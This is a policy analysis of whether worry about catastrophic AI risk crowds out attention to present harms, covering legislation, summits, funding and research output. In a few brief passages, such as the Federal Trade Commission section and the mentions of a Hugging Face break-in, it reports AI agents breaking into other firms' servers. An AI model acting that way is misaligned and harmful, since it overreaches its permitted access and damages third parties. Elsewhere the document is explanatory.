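Some people go further and claim that concern about one AI risk increases concern about the others. This is plausible because someone who learns a new way in which a technology could be dangerous is likely to trust it less in general. Swoboda and colleagues add that people who study extinction have to consider many routes to it, including some that start with present harms.

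The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi lean slightly in this direction. Six of their seven estimates of how reading about existential risk changed people's views of immediate risks are increases. But only one, a 0.18-point rise in Study 1, remained significant after the correction, and it came from the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi thought was muddled. Two of the other increases came from asking the same people the same question on different scales. The evidence for a spillover is therefore about as weak as the evidence for distraction. Sisco and colleagues' finding that worries about the pandemic and the climate rose together is probably better support, although it may only show that some people are more anxious than others.

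The evidence about institutions consists mostly of examples. Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He had considered two versions, one about individual opinions and one about the groups that try to influence policy, and he no longer thinks events support either. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

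## What governments and AI companies have acted on

Legislatures have limited sitting days and regulators have limited staff, so they might address catastrophic risks such as rogue agents at the expense of present harms such as deepfakes, or the reverse, even if individuals worry about both. If they do, a government that acts on catastrophic risk should do less about present harms than it did before, or less than a similar government that doesn't act on catastrophic risk.

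### Two laws in two weeks

California is home to most of the leading American AI companies, and in 2025 its legislature addressed both kinds of harm in one session. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* lists SB 53, on catastrophic risk, as enacted on 29 September and SB 243, on companion chatbots (those people use for friendship or emotional support), as enacted on 13 October.

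SB 53 requires large developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a plan for managing the risks and follow it. They also have to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using the models internally, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a survey by a firm that tracks state legislation. The law counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so it covers disasters much smaller than human extinction.

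California's SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Companies must also remind children every three hours to take a break. On the same day, California enacted AB 316, which stops a company from defending itself in court by arguing that its AI system caused the harm autonomously, whether the harm was to one person or a whole city.

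Governor Gavin Newsom had rejected tougher versions of both main laws. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophes. In 2025, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, and its supporters then pursued it as a ballot initiative. He seems to have cared more about how much a bill demanded of companies than about which kind of harm it addressed. Still, we can't tell from one state what its legislature would have done if nobody had mentioned the risk of extinction.

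### Counting the state laws

Lawmakers in all 50 states introduced 1,208 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. The table shows MultiState's figures alongside Brennen's (2026) count for the first half of 2026, from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The 2025 chatbot figure is from the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*.

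| Subject | Enacted in 2025 | Enacted in 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 144 | 109 |
| Deepfakes | 67 | no separate count |
| Chatbots | laws in 5 states | 14 laws on companion chatbots |
| Broad protection against discrimination | 0 | almost none, and Colorado cut back its earlier law |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 (California and New York) | 0 (Illinois followed later) |

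The total number of AI laws depends on which laws are counted. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues found 159 AI laws in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum lists only 27 for 2023 to 2025, because it leaves out laws that don't affect private companies that build or use AI. But no count includes more than a handful of laws on catastrophic risk. By October 2026 there were three, which are the subject of AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

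The table suggests that concern about catastrophe has not crowded present harms out of state legislatures. Deepfakes alone account for almost half of the 2025 laws. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) classifies 42 of the 64 deepfake laws adopted by 10 July as covering sexually explicit material and only 8 as covering political communications.

The number of laws is a poor measure of how much they require of AI companies, though. Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares the picture and place no duties on the company whose software made it. Of the 136 laws that MultiState had counted by November 2025, 110 placed no duties on private developers or on businesses using AI. SB 53 does place duties on developers, so a critic could fairly reply that legislators regulated AI companies to address catastrophic risk but responded to deepfakes mostly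 by regulating the people who make or share them.

This reply is less convincing for 2026, when chatbots became the most active area of legislation. Most of the 14 new chatbot laws build on those of California and New York, which impose duties on the companies themselves. Eight of the 14 came from states where Republicans control the governorship and both chambers, and six from states where Democrats do. At least six other laws restrict how health insurers use AI, for instance in refusing to cover treatment.

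### The bills that failed

Discrimination is the main exception. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad law on AI discrimination, covering systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators elsewhere introduced dozens of similar bills in 2025, but all of them failed. Virginia's came closest, passing the legislature before the governor vetoed it. Colorado postponed its own law to June 2026 and then narrowed it considerably. Texas did ban AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, but under its law unequal results alone do not prove intent. Error rates like those Buolamwini and Gebru measured would therefore not establish a violation by themselves.

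Efforts to regulate AI discrimination, the central concern of AI ethics, lost ground in the same two years that the first catastrophic-risk laws passed. The most important defeats happened in Colorado and Virginia, which have no law on catastrophic risk. This is evidence against the distraction hypothesis, even though the timing seems to support it. Discrimination bills also failed despite getting legislators' attention. Of the bills covered in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 11.7% concerned automated decisions and other high-risk uses, compared with 5.4% on AI safety and 2.9% on frontier models.

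Other causes explain the retreat better. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors thought the bills too burdensome for the industry. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes also explains part of the retreat. They add that the administration's attempt to block any AI regulation by states seems to have provoked several Democratic states into passing stronger laws, including New York's on frontier models. If they are right, the administration helped to defeat one kind of law and unintentionally helped the other to pass. The two trends would then share a cause, and neither would have produced the other.

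### Harms that a safety agenda leaves out

A count of laws can miss an earlier stage, when somebody decides what qualifies as a safety problem. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that the warnings of 2023 first dominated the English-language press and then reached the meetings that defined AI safety for everyone else, especially Britain's AI Safety Summit and a process among the G7 group of rich democracies. They say these meetings treated safety as a technical property of the most capable models, which made harms already on record hard to see, particularly harms to marginalised people who had little say in the meetings. They call this a "visibility gap".

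On this account, wrongful arrests can be neglected without anyone deciding that they are unimportant. An engineer can test whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but can't learn from testing a model what a police officer will do with a false facial recognition match. If governments set up institutes to test models, and the institutes define safety by what they can test, nobody is responsible for addressing such arrests.

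To show how much the meetings overlooked, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms described in them into 14 categories, covering harms to individuals, society and the natural world. A large share of the papers concerned bias and discrimination. The review is good evidence that researchers had recorded these harms, but not of what the summit discussed, since its newest paper dates from October 2023 and the summit took place that November. Grunewald's examination of the summit's programme is more useful for that.

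In March 2024, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla wrote to the US commerce secretary about the new American AI Safety Institute. They insisted that work on theoretical risks has to begin with the ways AI is hurting people now, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024). More recently, Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* raises a similar concern about poorer countries. It argues that safety frameworks assume countries have working courts, data protection authorities and a strong press, and that countries outside the network of safety institutes get no chance to shape the agenda or test the foreign systems their citizens use.

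*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of racial harm in AI research, covers 2,182 safety papers. None of them names Black communities, and 37% describe no harm to anyone. Harms to Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition appear mostly in ethics papers, as "bias". But very few of the safety papers address catastrophic harm either. Most are about what models do, such as producing forbidden outputs or failing to resist "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. The visibility gap looks real, but in research at least, a narrow technical idea of safety seems to contribute more to it than fear of extinction does.

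### What happened when safety went out of fashion

Governments then lost interest in catastrophe, which came close to testing whether talk of it had been keeping present harms off the agenda. If it had, those harms should have returned to the agenda.

Governments lost interest in catastrophic risks for a while. The next large summits were in Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026, and Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes the series as moving away from safety by the time of Paris. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the new themes as sovereignty, investment and adoption. Some present concerns gained attention in the Paris declaration, which covered inclusion, jobs and energy use, but Britain and the United States declined to sign it. Bias did not gain the attention that extinction risk had lost.

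Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. This is the best single example for Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument, because one announcement protected work on catastrophic risk and ruled out work on bias, a documented harm. But the institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse. The government was separating security from fairness, and both categories include present harms.

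American institutions changed in a similar way a few months later. The Commerce Department renamed the institute that had worried the civil liberties groups the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration was also resisting state laws on both frontier models and discrimination. The political change in Washington therefore explains a good deal of what happened to work on bias. Fear of catastrophe explains little of it, because that fear was losing influence too. The political change may not explain everything, though. British ministers could drop bias easily partly because they had founded their institute to study the most capable models, which gives the agenda-setting argument some support.

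In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think speculation about this risk harms the effort to regulate present AI. They also list signs that the speculation has influenced politics. The president of the European Commission repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech in September 2023, Bengio later chaired a working group on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047.

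These are signs that the idea reached powerful people, but Bareis and colleagues don't show which measure against present harms was lost as a result, and SB 1047 never became law. They also say that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen dismisses the argument that AI could cause human extinction, so his influence would more likely have the opposite effect.

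### A federal law in exchange for state laws

The two concerns came closest to a direct trade in Congress. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and would have *preempted* (overridden) state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. States would have given up laws that deal largely with chatbots, children and consumers in exchange for a federal law about catastrophe.

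AI safety advocates' objections to the draft federal framework suggest that catastrophe is not their only concern. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws. Those laws, he said in a report carried by ArcaMax, already "do far more for Americans on issues like child safety and consumer protections". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged it worse than nothing as written because the preemption was so sweeping.

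Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes his promise that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, and says it also aimed for uniform national standards. By December Trahan had a revised version without Obernolte's name on it. Neither that version nor the two rival bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this change remarkable.

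None of the three has passed, and federal bills on present harms have also struggled. The only federal law on the Future of Privacy Forum's list is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which since May 2026 has required websites to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent. A House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children in December 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Over the following summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, including one on developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This backlog could make bills compete for floor time, but so far it has delayed both kinds.

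### Washington and Brussels at the end of 2026

The federal government's attitude to catastrophic risk changed abruptly in 2026. Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials who had spent months dismissing the danger, despite three years of open letters, then began to take it seriously. By July the administration had restricted or delayed the release of several advanced models on national security grounds.

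| Measure | What it involves | Harm it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow | Catastrophe, including loss of control; its liability rules also cover smaller harms |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Federal approval before an advanced model's release | Dangerous frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Dangerous frontier models |
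| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Frontier models; the detailed standards are still to come |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Demands for documents from Anthropic and OpenAI | Harm to consumers, including from safety incidents and misuse of private data |
| European Union powers | Inspections, limits on sale, and fines | Large-scale risks from the most capable models; transparency and copyright for the rest |

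Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills. It would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. A small business harmed by an AI agent could presumably use that rule as easily as the victims of a disaster. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

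AI companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to know how much attention the auditors will give to harms short of catastrophe.

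CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, had demanded records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies from Anthropic and OpenAI. An old law written with misleading advertisements in mind is now being used against rogue agents as well. If a company promises that its systems are under control and those systems break into another firm's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, the promise itself may be an offence.

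A trade-off is easiest to suspect in Europe, where powers over the biggest AI models arrived before rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, which are much closer to the concerns of AI ethics. Both are part of the AI Act. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement the following spring to modify and simplify parts of the Act. The Commission attributed the postponement to unfinished technical standards and the cost to businesses, and concern about extinction played no visible part in it.

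### Whether warnings delay regulation

Many critics think the focus on future danger suits AI companies, because it lets regulation wait while companies that warn of disaster look responsible and get invited to help write the rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises a version of this argument from a 2024 blog post by Thorstad, who thinks companies use existential risk to present themselves as careful and to reduce the pressure on them to fix harms they already cause. In 2023, Lazar and Nelson noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with current harms, which is consistent with Thorstad's argument.

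If companies benefited from talk of catastrophe in this way, they should have welcomed laws about catastrophe, or at least preferred them to laws about chatbots. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. Some executives also used the critics' argument that such risks are a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future systems were speculative. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, objected to the focus on doomsday at the Bletchley summit. This argument is useful to a company facing a bill on catastrophic risk.

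In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models, but it then opposed state bills that would have regulated them. In 2026 it endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires outside audits from 2028. Engine, which speaks for startups, reports that OpenAI described this as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the whole country. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025. These positions suggest that the companies are comfortable with general warnings and with laws about transparency and audits, but much less comfortable with legal liability.

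Judging by the bills, rules of that sort are probably not meant to keep out competitors, although they cost large companies less than small ones and critics sometimes suspect that motive. The Great American AI Act, for example, reserved its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so those duties would not have applied to a startup.

The industry's trade associations treat laws on catastrophic risks and laws on present harms in much the same way. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association complains of broad definitions, complicated compliance and expansive liability in state proposals on frontier models, chatbots and digital replicas of people, and asks for one national approach. Technology trade groups also campaigned against the children's chatbot bill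 that Newsom vetoed. This is consistent with a general dislike of regulation and doesn't suggest that businesses are using one risk to hide another.

Yew and Judge (2025) make a subtler form of the charge in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They argue that companies develop technical safeguards partly to influence the law, because a firm that can point to a safeguard can argue that it needs less oversight. The safeguards they discuss include methods for aligning models with human intentions, but also encryption, synthetic data and techniques for reducing bias, so work on present harms can serve the same purpose. A company may claim to have removed the bias from its hiring software or to have made its next model safe, and in both cases it matters whether an outsider can check.

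Anthropic provided the clearest example of a company acting on its warnings to its own disadvantage. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This should help protect people from fraud and hacking now, as well as from a possible future pandemic.

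Six weeks without training a new model is expensive for a company competing with other developers, so the announcement is hard to dismiss as advertising. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes, whereas SB 53 and SB 243 bind a company even after it changes its mind.

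## Where the money and the researchers go

Philanthropists give far more to AI safety than to work on AI's present harms, according to published figures. The thirteen main safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations concerned with AI's effects on society, has promised an average of $100 million a year. Whether safety funding comes at the expense of work on present harms depends on what each total includes and where the money would otherwise have gone.

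### What the safety funders spend

The figures for safety come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, an online platform for small grants, compiles the bulletin from public grant lists, job adverts and a few private conversations, and labels which figures are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
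| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, provided almost three quarters of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's own figures differ slightly. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than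 in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly because its leaders now think AI could transform the world within a few years, and partly because researchers became able to use the money. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), more capable models made it easier to run useful safety experiments, so funding and talent, rather than ideas, became the main limits on progress.

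Some of the new grants are very large. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is getting more than $70 million over two years.

About a quarter of the total for 2026 is uncertain. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. Manifund based its $250 million estimate for the foundation on that statement and the foundation's wider plans.

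### Money for present harms

In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation and nine other funders, including Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment to work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Its definition of security includes driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending, the latter a standard concern of AI ethics.

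The foundations make some grants separately and others from a pooled fund. The fund's first round totalled just over $18 million, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, got $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to a programme that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI.

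More than half of the round, $10 million, was for an open call. Humanity AI (2026) began taking applications only in September, with a deadline of 21 October. It wanted projects on education, labour or the arts. A group that helps people after wrongful arrests would struggle to fit its work into any of these areas.

Several other funders support work on AI's effects on people today, though much of it is only partly about harm:

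- The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in October 2026, after launching a first fund of the same size in 2025. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes grants for community services, arts groups and local journalism. Recipients can use the money to explore what AI could do for them, so this is at least as much about spreading AI's benefits as about preventing harm.
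- Coefficient is offering $10–30 million for research and policy work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).
- Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, as Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions. Lost jobs are both a present harm and a forecast, so either side of the debate could claim this money.

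Public research money is hard to separate from private money. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropists. In the United States, the government's defence research agency, DARPA, and its National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding, controlling and testing AI systems. Both programmes count as safety funding, although the methods they pay for may have other uses.

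### Why the two totals are hard to compare

Dividing $1.85 billion by $100 million suggests that AI safety gets more than 18 times as much money as work on present harms. That ratio needs several corrections, some upward and some downward.

The safety total counts some dollars twice. For example, Coefficient made a three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants and is listed separately in the tally. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

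The total also includes work that isn't about AI. Macroscopic's $100 million covers everything it funds, including animal welfare. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving adds $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks to the $324 million recorded for its AI fund. The 2026 figure may instead be too low. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks generally, but Coefficient expects to spend more than that on AI alone and lists another $150 million separately for biosecurity.

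Humanity AI's $500 million figure has different problems. It is a five-year pledge, and the pooled round shows only part of what the ten foundations spend. They were already funding journalism, education and the arts, so they can count a grant for reporting on AI towards the total even if they would have made it anyway. But the figure leaves out research on AI's present harms funded by universities or other foundations.

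Some research serves both aims. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, usually counts as safety research, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics and safety researchers using some of the same tools. Both use autoencoders, for example, networks that compress data into a simpler form. Ethics researchers have used them to study bias in a model's internal representations, while safety researchers use them to look for recognisable concepts there. If a foundation pays for a better interpretability tool and an auditor later uses it to examine a lending model, the money still counts as safety funding.

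Neither total includes what companies spend on their own research. Anthropic does its safety and interpretability work in-house because the results are also commercially useful. Manifund's total also leaves out the $250 million worth of computing that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised British safety researchers over five years.

These corrections can shrink the gap but probably can't close it. If only half of the $1.85 billion went to AI safety, and funding for present harms were three times Humanity AI's yearly average, safety would still get about three times as much as work on present harms.

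Both sums are small beside the cost of building AI. Humanity AI's average yearly budget wouldn't pay for the development of one leading system. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, before much of the boom. That is almost 14 times what the safety funders expect to give in 2026 and about 250 times Humanity AI's yearly average. Even if one group of researchers received both budgets, it would still have far less money than the companies whose products it studies.

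### Where the money would otherwise go

Two causes compete for money if a dollar given to one would otherwise have gone to the other. Unequal budgets don't show that they compete. None of Humanity AI's ten founding members is among the thirteen safety funders in Manifund's table, so the two causes mostly rely on different donors, who could also spend their money on other things.

| Funder | What else it supports |
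|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Global health, farm animal welfare, housing, economic growth |
| OpenAI Foundation | Medical research, community groups, journalism |
| Macroscopic | Animal welfare, better reasoning and democracy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Climate change, animal welfare, human enhancement |
| Schmidt Sciences | Other sciences, including research that makes AI more capable |
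| Humanity AI's members | The arts, education, labour, democracy |

If Macroscopic stopped funding AI safety, its money would be more likely to go to helping farm animals than to helping people rejected by hiring software. If Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller safety funders, did the same, it might spend more on making AI more capable, which few people in AI ethics would welcome.

Coefficient Giving matters most because it spends the most money. It tries to divide its spending so that an extra dollar would do equal good anywhere within a cause, and sometimes across causes. It acknowledges that it still makes "some zero-sum budget decisions" between funds. Global health is the most likely to lose money in those decisions.

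Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the standard that a health programme now has to meet, roughly one year of healthy life for every $100. At that rate, $1 million buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. In one such programme, health workers in Burkina Faso give infants an antibiotic that reduced child deaths by about 14% in a large randomised trial. Nobody has comparable evidence for any grant to prevent an AI catastrophe, so global health competes with AI safety for money more strongly than AI ethics does, at least among donors who want proof of lives saved.

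In 2026 Coefficient increased its spending on both health programmes and AI safety. In July it raised its planned funding for health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. It expects the money to save the lives of tens of thousands of young children. It is also roughly tripling its spending on AI safety.

AI was one reason for the increase in health spending. Coefficient and its main donors expect much more philanthropic money to arrive, so they want to spend more now, while good opportunities still lack funding. They also think that AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that people will need less health aid later.

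This shows that AI safety did not take money from global health in 2026, but it could in later years. Health might have received more if nobody had worried about AI, and the increase may not last. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls it a one-off surge and warns that future funding depends on extremely volatile assets. If that funding doesn't come, the two causes will compete for a smaller budget.

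Coefficient also sometimes invests in companies that work on AI or biosecurity. To avoid having a financial interest in the policies it supports, it donates its shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for malaria nets. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

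The OpenAI Foundation is a better place to look for direct competition, because one organisation chooses between AI risks and the needs of local communities. It lists three programmes, which cover curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society, but these categories don't match the two sides of the debate. The resilience programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models and defences against biological and computer attacks. The largest competing use of the money may be medicine.

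### Money that has not chosen a cause

The strongest case for rivalry concerns donors who have not yet decided what to support. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make many of their employees and early investors rich. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that the two sales could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give about 20 times what the safety funders expect to spend in 2026.

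Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, if its stockholders approve. The fund would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own shares.

These donors will probably ask for advice, and many of the advisers closest to them specialise in catastrophic risk. Smith expects Coefficient to handle a large part of the new money and describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. In its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. If new donors rely mostly on people who share this focus, groups working on bias could miss out on money that had not been committed to either cause. This is the most plausible way for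 the distraction hypothesis to be true in philanthropy, but there is no evidence for it yet because most of the money hasn't arrived.

The early signs are mixed. When Anthropic explained what its fund might do, its main example was help for workers whose jobs AI threatens, possibly including direct payments, and none of its examples was about extinction. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because others already fund it. Donors who reason this way may avoid a cause that ten large foundations have just adopted, but they may also move away from AI safety as more donors fund it.

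### Papers and their authors

Research output is much more evenly divided than philanthropy. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of twelve major conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from more than 100,000.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
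|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |

Ethics papers slightly outnumber safety papers in conference proceedings, which miss a lot of safety work. The "safety" category is also broad, and includes research on whether present-day models work reliably on unfamiliar data. Still, an 18-to-1 ratio in philanthropy would be a very poor guide to what researchers study, because universities pay many of them regardless of what foundations fund.

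AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers: 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it addresses the other field's arguments (engagement) and how much it brings the two fields' concerns together (integration). They counted scores below 3 as low and the rest as high, which sorts the papers into four groups by how they deal with the other field.

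| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

Of the 3,536 papers whose full text was available, 95.4% were disengaged. A coexistence paper presents both sets of concerns without discussing the tension between them. A confrontational paper might argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to attempt bridging (2.14% against 1.19%).

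GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored the papers, and its scores did not agree very well with human ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when they found the explanations convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the second comparison was not independent, because the human raters had seen the model's answers. The table's figures for the small groups are therefore rough. Its figure for the large group is more reliable, since hundreds of papers would have to be reclassified before disengagement stopped being the norm.

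Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score means only that a paper doesn't discuss them. Someone who proves a theorem about fairness has no particular reason to mention rogue agents. A paper that cites the other field in passing also counts as disengaged. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers refer to the other field at least once.

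The split between the two fields most clearly hinders work on subjects that need both. Only six of the 163 papers that don't ignore the other field discuss whether AI systems that are safe individually will be safe together. The Hugging Face break-in showed why this question matters.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two communities are by looking at who writes papers together. Their main measure is *homophily*, the share of collaborations that connect two people in the same group. It was 83.1%, and they concluded that both communities are deeply insular.

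That figure appears to leave out the people most likely to connect the fields. To study the network, Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of these had a mixed record. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stay within the group. These numbers fit together if the calculation ignores mixed authors:

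1. Start with 100 collaborations between safety authors. If these are 73.5% of the total for safety, there must be about 36 collaborations between safety and ethics authors.
2. If those 36 are the remaining 31.8% for ethics, there must be about 77 collaborations between ethics authors.
3. The overall share within groups is then (100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%.

In this network, specialists usually work with specialists of the same kind. The preference is strong, since only about half of their collaborations would stay within one group if they chose partners at random from both. But these specialists are a minority of the people in the network. The rest, about half, have written something that touches both fields, although a single keyword from the other list was enough to put an author in the mixed category.

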